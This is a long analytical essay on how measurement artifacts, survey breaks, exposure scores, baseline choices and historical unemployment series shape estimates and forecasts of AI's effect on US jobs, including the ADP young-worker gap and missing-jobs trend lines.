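*Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) measured changes in the tasks within occupations using O\*NET, a government database that lists each occupation's tasks. Among occupations that matched directly between the 2018 and 2022 versions, 46% had at least some change in their tasks, though their titles and codes stayed the same. Hand packers and team assemblers were among those that changed most. This figure also has artifacts, because O\*NET's staff update only some occupations at a time. A new task list may record a change that happened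 years earlier, and tasks may have changed in occupations whose lists haven't been updated.

*Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) found that the overlap in tasks between occupations changed substantially between 1977 and 2018, with the direction and size of the change varying among 12 major groups. The work itself was therefore less stable in these decades than the occupational data suggest. AI could also change work in ways these data miss. An accountant who hands half the work to a program is still counted as an accountant in the survey, and employment shares will not change unless firms then hire more or fewer accountants relative to other workers.

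### The years since ChatGPT

In October 2025, the Budget Lab, a policy research center at Yale, published its first report on how the occupational mix has changed since ChatGPT's release. The report used the dissimilarity index to compare the change over the 33 months after November 2022 with the change over similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* describes the report, and researchers who worked on it give their own account in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*.

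The occupational mix had changed slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than in the earlier periods. But the faster change had begun before the release, in 2021 according to TechRepublic's *Study*, which adds that AI's effect so far seems negligible compared with the job changes of the 1940s and 1950s. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Budget Lab's October 14, 2026 update still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, and that shifts in the occupational mix had not clearly followed AI's arrival.

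The comparison depends on the starting dates, because each curve shows how far the occupational mix has moved since a date the researchers chose. ChatGPT has a clear release date, but computers and the internet spread gradually. If the computer curve starts before most offices had computers, its first years mostly show ordinary change, and AI will look disruptive beside it. A later start would include more of the computer's effects and make AI look milder.

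A curve close to the earlier ones is good evidence against a sudden, large movement of workers between occupations. The researchers say their method could miss a small fire on the stove but "would clearly detect if the house was burning down". But the index alone could miss even a large loss of jobs. If AI eliminated one job in ten in every occupation, employment would fall by 10%, but each occupation's share would stay the same and the index would be zero. The Budget Lab therefore also checked whether more of the unemployed came from occupations exposed to AI, and found no such pattern.

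Losses in a small group could also go unnoticed. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). If this group made up 3% of all workers, the loss would move the index by only about 0.3 points, less than the sampling noise in the 20-group example. Older workers joining the same occupations could offset even that small change.

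The earlier start of the shift also does not rule out an effect of AI after 2022. If the pandemic's disruption had faded by then and AI had replaced it as a cause of change, the curve would look much the same. To separate the two effects, researchers need to know which occupations changed, because the index treats a decline in waiters the same as a decline in programmers.

The resemblance to computers also offers only limited reassurance about the long run. In Deming and colleagues' data, secretaries, typists and similar office workers fell from 5.8% of US jobs in 1990 to 2.2% in 2024. The group lost more than 60% of its share, but because the loss was spread over 34 years, it added only about one point per decade to the dissimilarity index. That period included some of the calmest decades on record.

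## Faults and choices in measuring AI's effect on jobs today

Researchers measuring AI's effect on jobs since 2022 have far better data than Lebergott had, but these data contain artifacts too. Several official series changed or broke off in the few years when an effect of AI would appear. Researchers also choose which workers to compare, and from which date, and these choices explain much of the disagreement among their results.

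### Recent breaks in US statistics

Fewer households now answer the Current Population Survey. According to the Atlanta Fed's *More than missing data* (2026), 79% responded in September 2020. The rate then fell by more than two percentage points a year, dropped below 70% in 2024, and lost almost five more points between September and November 2025. If response falls from 79% to 65%, the survey has 18% fewer responding households and its standard errors grow by about 10%. Bias could do more harm than this modest loss of precision, for example if young people without work are harder to reach than those with jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) warns that response rates "don't relate well to nonresponse bias", so the falling rate doesn't show how large that bias is.

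The survey has no data for October 2025, when the federal government was shut down, and BLS announced that it would not collect them retroactively. The gap also made the November estimates slightly less precise. Households stay in the survey for four months at a time, so three-quarters of one month's sample is normally also in the next month's. BLS uses the change among these households to make its estimates more precise. In November it had to measure the change since September, and BLS notes that only half of those two samples overlapped.

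The missing October 2025 data matter little for a comparison over several years. They matter more to someone looking for a sudden change in late 2025, because the fourth-quarter average now covers only November and December. Comparisons with earlier fourth quarters are safer if they leave out October in those years too. The gap also breaks the links between interviews in studies that follow the same people over time, a problem *A Missing Piece* (Rodgers) discusses. BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) describes plans to change the survey, which may cause another break in the data. The last major redesign, in 1994, affected the measured unemployment rate.

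New population controls cause a different kind of break. The survey measures the share of people who work, and BLS multiplies that share by a separate population estimate, called a control, to get the number of workers. Each January BLS updates the control without revising earlier months. The January 2025 update added about 2.9 million people to the population, mainly because of higher immigration estimates. This raised the official employment figure by about 2 million without any new hiring, and barely changed the unemployment rate.

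This could distort studies that count workers by occupation. If recent immigrants are more likely to work in construction, cleaning and other jobs with little AI exposure, the update raised measured employment in those jobs relative to exposed ones. Total employment was about 160 million, so if all 2 million had gone to the less exposed half of jobs, that half would have appeared to grow by 2.5% at most. This error would make AI look more harmful than it is. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) dates the workplace spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to the same month as the update, so the update's effect could be mistaken for theirs.

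Monthly job counts by industry come from a separate survey of employers. Its response rate is about 40%, according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* Once a year, BLS replaces the survey's figure for March with a nearly complete count from unemployment insurance records and spreads the correction evenly over the preceding eleven months. The correction for March 2025 removed about 900,000 jobs, a little over half a percent of the total. *Federal Statistics* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that users considered the data generally adequate but less useful for timely decisions when revisions were large.

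The same percentage correction applied to about 32 million white-collar jobs would remove roughly 180,000 of them, a quarter of the recent decline in white-collar employment that researchers have linked to AI. Estimates made before and after such a revision can therefore differ noticeably. Spreading the correction evenly also makes a sudden change in hiring look gradual, as Lebergott's straight lines between censuses do.

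In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. Under the old question, the share using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025. Esposito and Zhang (2026) report in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* that the share was 17% at first under the new question and 24% by October 2026. Joining the two series makes AI use appear to rise by 14 percentage points in a year, but half of that rise came with the new question.

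This break affects estimates of how fast AI is spreading, but not employment figures. If a forecaster divided the jobs lost in that year by the apparent rise in AI use, the estimated loss per percentage point of adoption would be about half its true size. Esposito and Zhang also compare the 24% with the 25% of workers who used a computer at work in 1984, seven years after the first mass-market personal computers. The similarity depends on the broader question, and the comparison is between a share of businesses and a share of workers.

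### The 19% gap among young workers

The most prominent evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from the payroll records of ADP, which handles payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks the firms that appeared in these records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper ranks occupations by AI exposure, a score for how much of the work AI could do, and divides them into fifths.

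The 11% fall in young workers' employment since ChatGPT's release took place in the two most exposed fifths. In the other three, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10% between November 2022 and June 2026. For every 100 young workers at the start, there were then 89 in the exposed jobs and 110 in the others. The headline figure compares the two:

1 − 89/110 = 0.19, or 19%

The 19% is therefore how far young workers' employment in exposed jobs has fallen behind, not how much it has fallen. If the less exposed jobs had not grown, the gap would have been 11%. The same records give very different figures for workers aged 22 to 25 depending on the comparison:

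| Comparison, November 2022 to June 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| All jobs | down 2% |
| The two most exposed fifths | down 11% |
| The two most exposed fifths, relative to the other three | 19% lower |
| The most exposed fifth against the least exposed | 18 points lower |
| The same, allowing for the share of college graduates in each occupation | 9 points lower |

(The last two rows use firms that ADP could follow from 2018.)

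Young people who move between the two groups can also widen the gap without any loss of employment. If each group starts with 100 workers and ten people take less exposed jobs instead of exposed ones, the groups end up with 110 and 90 workers, a gap of 18%, although all 200 people are employed. Some of this probably happened, since total employment of the age group fell by only 2%. But growth in less exposed jobs did not offset the whole decline, while total employment in the ADP sample rose by about 6%. A forecaster who multiplied 19% by the number of young people in exposed jobs would overstate how many had lost work.

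The headline figure has risen with each version of the study, from 13% to 16% to 19%, but the last figure is not comparable with the first two. Those came from a regression that controlled for events affecting whole firms, while the latest is the simple comparison above. By that simple comparison, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has since widened by four points, not six.

A second comparison is with workers aged 35 to 49, whose employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%. A slump in demand for the products of software firms or call centers should have hurt these workers too, so the growth in their employment is evidence for a cause that particularly affects beginners. AI could be such a cause if it replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from experience.

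A general slowdown in hiring could also produce this difference between ages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap came from less hiring, not from more people leaving or losing jobs. When firms stop hiring for any reason, existing employees keep their jobs but new graduates can't get in. Exposed jobs depend especially on new graduates because more of them require a degree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, which weakens the explanation.

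Controlling for education changes the estimate the most, but it isn't clear whether doing so is right. The pandemic disrupted schools and colleges, so employers may have hired fewer young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. In that case, the smaller estimate of 9 points is better. But AI may threaten some occupations because they rely on knowledge taught in college, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The smaller estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% range from about zero to 20 points.

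### Whether the decline began before ChatGPT

The labor market was already changing before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a convenient starting date for measuring AI's effect on jobs. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates eight months earlier, and technology firms were ending a pandemic hiring boom. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate how likely workers in 22 broad occupational groups were to be claiming benefits.

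Workers in occupations exposed to AI usually have a lower risk of unemployment than workers in unexposed ones, typically by 20 to 80%. This advantage began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some later quarters. After ChatGPT's release, risk in the most exposed occupations stabilized instead of rising faster. Frank and colleagues estimated a large additional effect after the release, but it was no longer significant once they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates. A researcher who only compared the years before and after ChatGPT would therefore have attributed to AI a change that higher interest rates could explain.

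The claims data are less informative about young people. Someone who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so a fall in hiring of graduates would barely show up in the data. The rise in claims also started from an unusually low point in early 2022, and claims later settled near their pre-pandemic level, so part of the early rise may have been a return to normal.

The interest rate calculation also cannot cleanly separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates. Rates rose during 2022 and 2023, just as people started to use AI at work, and there has been only one such cycle since ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead compared occupations that had been equally sensitive to interest rates in the past. Their estimate for young workers barely changed, from 17.9 points to 17.8. But they measured sensitivity with data from before 2020, which mostly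 reflect industries that produce goods, so their measure may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. Iscenko and Millet (2026) also reject the view that AI explains the decline in young workers' employment.

Frank and colleagues' data on graduates are a more direct challenge. In about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, classes from 2021 onward entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. The gap opened before ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT did not cause the initial decline.

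One result in the same study shows how a cutoff date can create a trend. Graduates who went into highly exposed jobs used to find them faster than their classmates found other jobs, but in the full data this advantage reversed after 2022. The job records end in December 2024, so Frank and colleagues observed recent classes for less time than earlier ones and missed their slowest job seekers. When they observed every class for the same length of time, the advantage shrank but did not reverse.

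The ADP records also cover the period before ChatGPT, so researchers can test how much the starting date matters. Exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic because people could do many of them from home. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Starting from mid-2020 would therefore include the end of a temporary boom and nearly double the apparent decline. By November 2022, the relative position of exposed jobs was about the same as before the pandemic, so starting from either 2018–2019 or November 2022 gives a decline of 17 or 18 points.

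A correction after the boom therefore can't explain the later decline. The gap also kept widening after interest rates peaked and began to fall, which interest rates alone can't easily explain. The early start shows that something other than generative AI was hurting these jobs in 2022, but that cause may not still have been responsible in 2026. Remote work is one possible cause, since it may make beginners harder to train and is more common in jobs exposed to AI.

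### Payroll records against surveys

ADP's records are detailed and available quickly, but its clients aren't a random sample of employers. The firms in the study are larger than average. They overrepresent manufacturing, wholesale trade and occupations highly exposed to AI, and underrepresent shops, hotels and restaurants. The main sample includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, so it contains no new firms and none that closed. About 30% of the records lack a job title, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues filled in some of the missing titles from the same worker's other records.

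They checked the results against the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell 13.2 points relative to the least exposed in the ADP data, but only 2.2 points in the survey. The survey's 95% range runs from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 1.1, so its sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. Either employers like ADP's clients cut back on young workers much more than others did, or the two sources classify jobs differently. Anyone who applies the 19% figure to the whole country assumes that this difference doesn't matter.

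The monthly household survey has since begun to show a decline too. Dominski and colleagues used it to compare the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026. They found no loss of total employment in occupations where AI exposure had risen most, but the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of the rise in exposure. The decline was only 3 to 5% in three-year periods ending in 2025, and they found no such pattern between 2017 and 2022.

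The 8% and ADP's figures are in different units, which makes the 8% look much smaller. It is the decline for each standard deviation of exposure, about the gap between an average office job and an average computer job. If exposure followed a bell curve, the average of the top fifth would be about 2.8 standard deviations above that of the bottom fifth, and the decline between them would compound to about 21%, close to the ADP result. The match may be partly coincidence because the two studies define exposure and youth differently, but by mid-2026 the household survey and the payroll records no longer differed much.

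The results of both studies also depend on what happens in jobs with little exposure to AI. Dominski and colleagues found that most of the decline came from office and customer service work, measured against health care and other service jobs, where the number of young workers held up. Demand for health care grows as the population ages, so part of the difference may reflect hiring in hospitals and care homes. Software development and other technical jobs, which receive much of the public attention, contributed little to the result.

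The decline was concentrated among young people without a college degree, who receive less attention than graduates. Their unemployment rate did not rise, which fits a fall in entry better than a rise in layoffs. Remote work could explain some of the decline. Controlling for changes in each occupation's remote work barely changed the estimate, but also controlling for the overall level of remote work reduced the estimate by up to half.

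The unemployment rate can therefore look reassuring even if young people are losing opportunities. Dominski and colleagues list Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), who used data on actual AI use, among several studies that found little overall effect on employment, unemployment or earnings in exposed occupations. That result is compatible with a decline in employment among the youngest workers. In the ADP sample, people aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of all employees, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%.

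Evidence from abroad is less consistent with a large effect. Administrative records in the Nordic countries show little effect on young workers, according to Dominski and colleagues. Esposito and Zhang report that a study of Danish workers ruled out effects larger than 2% on earnings and hours two years after the workers began using AI. Administrative records aren't affected by falling survey response, and Danish workers have access to the same AI tools. But a study of people who already have jobs leaves out people whom employers never hired. Employers in different countries may also respond to AI at different speeds.

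### How researchers score exposure

Almost all of these studies depend on a score for each occupation, and the score is an estimate too. The main one in the ADP study comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who had both people and the language model GPT-4 judge the tasks in the government's O\*NET database. A task counts fully if a language model alone could halve the time it takes at the same quality. It counts half if that would require additional software built around the model:

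exposure = share of tasks a model could speed up alone + ½ × share that would need extra software

An occupation with ten equally important tasks, three of the first kind and four of the second, scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The score measures what AI could do, not whether anyone uses it or whether it replaces workers. If lawyers can draft contracts twice as fast, they might take on more clients, or their firm might hire fewer lawyers.

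Scores based on actual use are meant to reflect more closely what happens at work. The Anthropic Economic Index, published by the company that makes the AI model Claude, records which tasks people use Claude for and whether Claude does the task or helps a person do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of use in which Claude does the task, but had no clear relationship with use in which Claude helps. This is some of their best evidence that AI itself is involved, since there is no obvious reason why interest rates would hurt young workers in jobs with the first kind of use but not the second.

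However, usage scores depend on one company's customers, and they are unreliable for jobs in which people rarely use its product, Claude. In the two groups of occupations with the lowest share of helping uses, the average occupation accounted for less than 0.1% of conversations, so a low score may mean only that few people in the job use Claude. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the group comparison with newer usage data, the pattern for helping uses became less clear.

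Another weakness of most scores is that they treat AI's abilities as fixed. To address this, Dominski and colleagues split 19,281 O\*NET tasks into 99,157 smaller ones and had three language models judge each at four stages of AI, from before chatbots to agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Their estimates use the change in exposure between stages, so if AI could already do part of a job before ChatGPT, only what newer systems added counts. This could be one reason they emphasize different occupations than Brynjolfsson and colleagues do.

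The choice of exposure score doesn't seem to create the decline among the youngest workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five alternatives, and employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 10 to 13% with each. But all these scores rank desk jobs above manual jobs, so the decline could still have another cause that affected desk jobs in general. Finer distinctions between occupations are less reliable, because different language models give substantially different scores to the same occupation. Averaging scores across occupations adds further error. Frank and colleagues had claims data only for broad groups, and gave each detailed occupation in a group equal weight, so a small occupation affected the group's score as much as one with a million workers.

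### Jobs missing from a trend

Instead of using exposure scores, some researchers estimate how many jobs there would have been if earlier growth had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with 33.4 million if employment had followed its 2005–2019 path. The report attributes the shortfall of 1.5 million to employers not hiring people in the first place, and suggests that AI, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may all have contributed.

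Levanon, Burning Glass's chief economist, had already calculated a shortfall twice as large in *Three Million Missing Jobs*. Levanon extended the 2015–2019 growth rate of 1.9% a year to early 2026 and found that employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services was 3 million, or about 8%, below that trend. The two estimates probably cover somewhat different industries, since Levanon's figures imply about 34.5 million actual jobs. But the shortfall also depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. At 1.2% a year instead of 1.9%, Levanon's shortfall would be about 1.4 million.

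An invented industry shows how the years chosen for the trend can create a shortfall or remove it. The industry has 100 jobs in 2007, 94 in 2010 after a recession, 102 in 2015, 110 in 2019, 118 in 2022 after a hiring boom, and 116 in 2026. Drawing a straight line through two of the earlier years and extending it to 2026 gives these results:

| Line drawn through | Jobs added per year | Jobs expected in 2026 | Actual jobs compared with the line |
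|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 and 2019 | 0.8 | 115.8 | 0.2 above |
| 2010 and 2019 | 1.8 | 122.4 | 6.4 below |
| 2015 and 2019 | 2.0 | 124.0 | 8.0 below |
| 2007 and 2022 | 1.2 | 122.8 | 6.8 below |

A trend line that starts in 2010 treats the recovery from a recession as normal growth, and one that ends in 2022 does the same with the hiring boom. Drawing the line through two years at similar stages of the business cycle, such as 2007 and 2019, avoids both problems, although it assumes that the recession's lasting damage will recur. The result also depends on the date of the final comparison. In 2022 the industry was 2.7 jobs above the line through 2010 and 2019, and in 2026 it was 6.4 below it.

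Levanon considers 1.9% a structural growth rate because it stayed steady for five years across several sectors. But all five years were part of one long expansion, during which unemployment fell from 5.7% to below 4%. Employers could grow by hiring the unemployed, which can't continue indefinitely. The Burning Glass and RAISE US report uses a longer period that includes the recession of 2007–09, so its baseline is less likely to reflect a recovery instead of a trend. The estimate also depends on whether the baseline grows by a fixed percentage or a fixed number of jobs. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that these industries added an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019. Adding that number each year reduces Levanon's shortfall to about 2.4 million.

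Applying the method to a period before generative AI shows how it can mislead. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' payroll figures, professional and business services grew from about 12.8 million jobs in 1995 to 16.7 million in 2000. If that growth had continued in a straight line, the sector would have had about 22 million jobs by 2007. It had about 18 million. Generative AI can't have caused that shortfall of 4 million. The projection was too high because the late 1990s were an unusually good time for these industries.

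Levanon's better evidence is the timing and spread of the shortfall. White-collar employment had nearly returned to the trend line by late 2022, then kept falling further behind. By early 2026 the information, finance, and professional and business sectors were each about 8% short, so the end of a boom in technology hiring can't explain most of the shortfall. Output in these industries kept growing, which suggests that firms needed fewer workers and didn't just have fewer customers. A change in how firms use labor is therefore plausible, but AI is only one possible reason.

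Measuring employment from its peak guarantees a decline. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, according to Irwin and Brown, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Axios dates the peak to November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared and a period of very rapid hiring ended. The Burning Glass and RAISE US report has a similar problem with its baseline for job postings. In industries that use AI widely, the share of entry-level postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. That average includes the hiring boom, which may raise it, and the year being studied, which lowers it.

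### Why losses may appear before new jobs

Job gains can take longer to appear in the data than job losses, even if AI creates as many jobs as it removes. An existing firm has customers and staff, so once AI makes the work cheaper, it can stop hiring almost immediately. A new business needs time to develop a product and find buyers. Esposito and Zhang point out that its founder may work alone for years before hiring anyone, and payroll statistics don't count that work. The ADP sample is particularly likely to miss these businesses because it includes few firms with under ten employees.

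Suppose AI removes 100,000 jobs a year and creates 100,000 others, but the new jobs enter the statistics two years late. After two years, the data show a loss of 200,000 jobs, even though total employment has not changed. This false loss stays at 200,000 while the pace is steady and grows if AI begins to remove and create jobs faster.

The computer era offers some support for this sequence. Between 1982 and 1998, new US firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms had a net loss of almost a million. By 1998, firms started in 1978 or later supplied 42% of payroll jobs. Much of this would have happened without computers, because new firms always add jobs and some old ones always shrink. Esposito and Zhang therefore compared industries with different exposure to automation, which they estimated from patents.

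By 1982, industries with one standard deviation more exposure had lost about 5 percentage points more employment at their existing firms, measured against total employment in 1978. New firms had made up less than one point of that. These early losses are well supported. By 1998, the estimated loss was 9.4 points and the estimated gain at newer firms was 5.9 points, but with standard errors of 6.6 and 7.2 points, neither estimate is statistically significant.

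Esposito and Zhang built a model in which AI's benefits spread over seven years. In it, paid hours fall by at most 0.23% and recover after about seven years. If work in new activities takes one to three years on average to reach the statistics, the measured fall becomes 0.6 to 1.0%, and the measured recovery takes 7.7 to 11.7 years. These numbers depend on assumptions about how quickly firms expand and how people respond to higher incomes, so they are more an illustration of how large the error could be than a prediction. Both researchers are affiliated with micro1, an AI company that may have an interest in the conclusion that early losses are temporary.

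The evidence on new businesses is mixed. Esposito and Zhang cite studies that found 10 to 20% more business formation in industries where AI can help people start a firm. The number of businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs. Esposito and Zhang calculate that the sales of these additional businesses equal the pay of 1.3 million payroll jobs. That overstates the work involved, because sales also have to cover expenses and most businesses without employees are part-time. The counts also don't show that AI caused the increase.

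In payroll data up to early 2026, industries more exposed to AI had neither larger losses at existing workplaces nor more hiring at new ones. Esposito and Zhang's model predicts this result, but they acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls. The delay before new businesses hire can't explain missing jobs indefinitely. If work in new businesses takes an average of one to three years to reach payrolls, many of the businesses started in 2024 should be hiring by the end of 2027.

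## Turning a historical baseline into an AI employment forecast

Evidence on AI's effects since 2022 covers only a few years, so forecasts for 2030 depend on older data or on assumptions about how AI will differ from earlier technologies. A forecaster can test how much the older data matter by changing the baseline while keeping the question and method fixed. Suppose the question is how likely US unemployment is to average at least 10% in a future year.

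### The chance of mass unemployment

One method uses nothing but past unemployment rates. It assumes that the highest rates follow a power law, also called a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a rate of at least x is:

P(X ≥ x) = C · x^(−α)

C and α are constants, and a larger α makes extreme values rarer. On logarithmic scales, this relationship is a straight line. A forecaster can therefore plot the share of years at or above each rate, fit a line to the points for the highest rates, and extend it to rates that have never occurred. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applied this method to epidemic deaths, fitting the line to ever more extreme parts of the data.

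The 76 official annual unemployment rates for 1948–2023 average 5.7%, with a maximum of 9.7% in 1982. A power-law line through the eight highest has an exponent α of about 8, so doubling an unemployment rate divides the probability of reaching it by roughly 275. Extending the line gives an annual chance of about 2% that unemployment is at least 10%, and about one in 14,000 that it is at least 20%.

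The estimated chance of 10% unemployment depends on how many years the line is fitted to. The plotted points curve downward, so a line through only the years with the highest rates is steeper. Using just the two highest rates lowers the estimate from 2% to less than 0.2%. Those two years are the closest to 10% unemployment, but the slope of the line then depends on a difference of a tenth of a percentage point between them.

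The starting year matters far more. The 1948–2023 line implies that unemployment reaches 20% about once in 14,000 years. Yet it did so in four years of the 1930s in Lebergott's figures, and in two years in Darby's, which count relief workers as employed. The table counts the years at or above two thresholds. The higher counts use Lebergott's figures before 1941, and the lower ones use Romer's smoothed version for 1890–1930 and Darby's for 1931–1940. The lower count at 10% leaves out 1936, which is 9.9% in one version of Darby's figures and 10.1% in another.

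| Period | Years | At least 10%, higher count | At least 10%, lower count | At least 12%, higher count | At least 12%, lower count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890–1930 | 41 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 1931–1940 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| 1941–1947 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1948–2023 | 76 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole period | 134 | 17 | 12 | 15 | 8 |

Fitting a new line to the tenth of all 134 years with the highest unemployment gives an annual chance of at least 20% unemployment of about 2.8% with the higher figures and 1.7% with the lower ones. Leaving out the years before 1948 changes the estimate by a factor of more than 200, compared with less than two for the choice between the two sets of figures.

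A forecaster could reasonably leave out the years before 1948, because bank deposits now have federal insurance, laid-off workers can claim benefits, and central banks respond to slumps more forcefully than they did in 1931. But the forecaster would then be assuming that these institutions would also contain a shock from AI, which they have never faced.

High unemployment usually lasts, so neighboring years are not independent. The 17 years in the higher count come from only three slumps, in 1893–98, 1921 and 1931–40, and the 12 in the lower count come from two. If each year had an independent chance of 17 in 134, the chance of at least one year of 10% unemployment in the next five would be 49%. Counting three separate slumps in 134 years instead gives a five-year chance of about 11%. With so few slumps, that estimate has a 95% range of roughly 2 to 29%.

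Romer advised against using the corrected series where exact values are crucial, as they are when counting years above a threshold. The corrected rates for 1894–98 run from 11.1 to 12.4%. Raising all five by half a point, a typical error for a single year, would increase the number of years at or above 12% from two to four, and lowering them by half a point would reduce it to zero. All five years would stay above 10% either way, although the method behind the correction fits the 1890s poorly.

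How a forecast defines its event can matter as much as the historical series. Monthly unemployment passed 10% in 1982 and reached 10% in 2009. *The Year With the Highest Jobless Rate in the Past Century* (McIntyre, 2022) gives 14.7% for April 2020. None of those years averaged 10%. A forecast of "10% unemployment" that doesn't specify an annual average could therefore come true in the kind of slump that has happened three times since 1948.

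### How much of a rise would remain

Suppose AI raises unemployment by five percentage points in one year. If a constant share r of any excess carries over to the next year, the excess after n years is 5 · rⁿ. Using the autocorrelations of the historical series for r gives very different recoveries:

| Source of the yearly persistence | r | Points left after one year | Points left after two years |
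|---|---|---|---|
| Lebergott, 1900–1930 | 0.254 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Romer's rebuilt post-war series, average | 0.46 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Official rate, 1948–1982 | 0.579 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Official rate, three decades to 2011 | 0.89 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

(The last estimate comes from quarterly data, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.)

A forecaster relying on the pre-war series would expect the problem to be almost over in two years, while one relying on recent decades would expect most of it to remain. The rebuilt series show that part of the gap between the first and third rows is an artifact of Lebergott's method. The gap between the third and fourth rows is larger, and it can't be an artifact of that method because both rows use the modern household survey.

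Even the first comparison is uncertain, because with sampling error included, the amount remaining after two years could be between zero and 1.8 points using the pre-war estimate and between 0.5 and 3.6 points using the official one.

The calculation also assumes that the gap between unemployment and its average shrinks by the same proportion every year, so the correlation between rates two years apart should equal the square of the one-year correlation. This holds in the official data for 1948–1982, where squaring 0.579 gives 0.34, the measured two-year correlation. In the pre-war data, squaring 0.254 gives 0.06, but the measured two-year correlation is −0.255, which would put unemployment 1.3 points below its average after two years. A formula with a single r therefore describes the pre-war series poorly, whatever the value of r.

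The formula assumes that the shock happens once. If AI adds one point of new unemployment every year for five years, the excess at the end is 1.3 points with the pre-war r, 2.2 with the official one and 4.0 with the recent one. With the pre-war r, people find work almost as fast as AI displaces them, so unemployment barely builds up. The formula also assumes that unemployment returns to its old average, which is part of what people disagree about.

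### Whether past rates apply to AI

People who trust base rates, the frequencies of past events, point out that automation has been under way for two centuries and that the annual unemployment rate since 1948 has trended upward by only 1.4 percentage points per century. That trend explains less than 4% of the variation in the rate. They also make the weak argument that the world economy's growth has sped up enormously since before farming without producing mass unemployment. Nobody measured unemployment for most of that time, and the concept hardly applies to hunter-gatherers.

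A base rate can also take current economic conditions into account. *Unemployment Risk* found that large rises in US unemployment are more likely when inflation or credit growth is high and when unemployment is low. A forecaster starting from low unemployment should therefore expect a somewhat greater risk of a large rise than in an average year, even without AI. *Who's at Risk?* (2025) cites a 2022 estimate by Kiley that a fifth of three-year changes in unemployment are rises of at least 1.9 percentage points. Going from 4.2%, the rate in June 2026, to 10% in three years would take a rise about three times that size.

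The opposing argument is that AI is fundamentally different from any past technology. Anthropic (2026), in its economic policy framework, writes that AI may become "a general substitute for human labor". When machines took over spinning or switching telephone calls, people could still do other work better than the machines. If AI learns new tasks as quickly as people do, it may already have taken the jobs that displaced workers would have moved into. AI could also spread faster than earlier machines. In English bootmaking, the workforce adjusted through retirement and new entrants, but faster adoption would leave less time for this.

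Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use the ratio of new tasks for people to tasks that machines take over. They cite Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones between 1947 and 1987, but that between 1987 and 2017 there were only about half as many new tasks as automated ones. The decline suggests that this ratio can change even without AI. It doesn't show that the ratio will fall to zero, which Korinek and colleagues assume in their most extreme scenario.

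A forecaster doesn't have to choose one side outright. If q is the probability that AI breaks with the past, the overall chance of mass unemployment is:

P = q · P(new) + (1 − q) · P(old)

Suppose the five-year chance is 11% if history applies, as in the count of slumps above, and 60% if it doesn't. With a q of 20%, the overall chance is 21%. Replacing the 11% with 2% lowers it to 14%, while raising q to 50% instead increases it to about 36%. The 60% and the values of q are invented, but the example shows that better historical data can't settle the argument, because most of the disagreement is about q and P(new), and unemployment figures from 1894 provide little evidence about either.

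The two sides can also agree about AI and still disagree about unemployment. If AI did nearly all work and people lived on other income, few would look for jobs, and the unemployment rate could be close to zero. Someone who forecasts low unemployment therefore doesn't necessarily expect people to keep their jobs.

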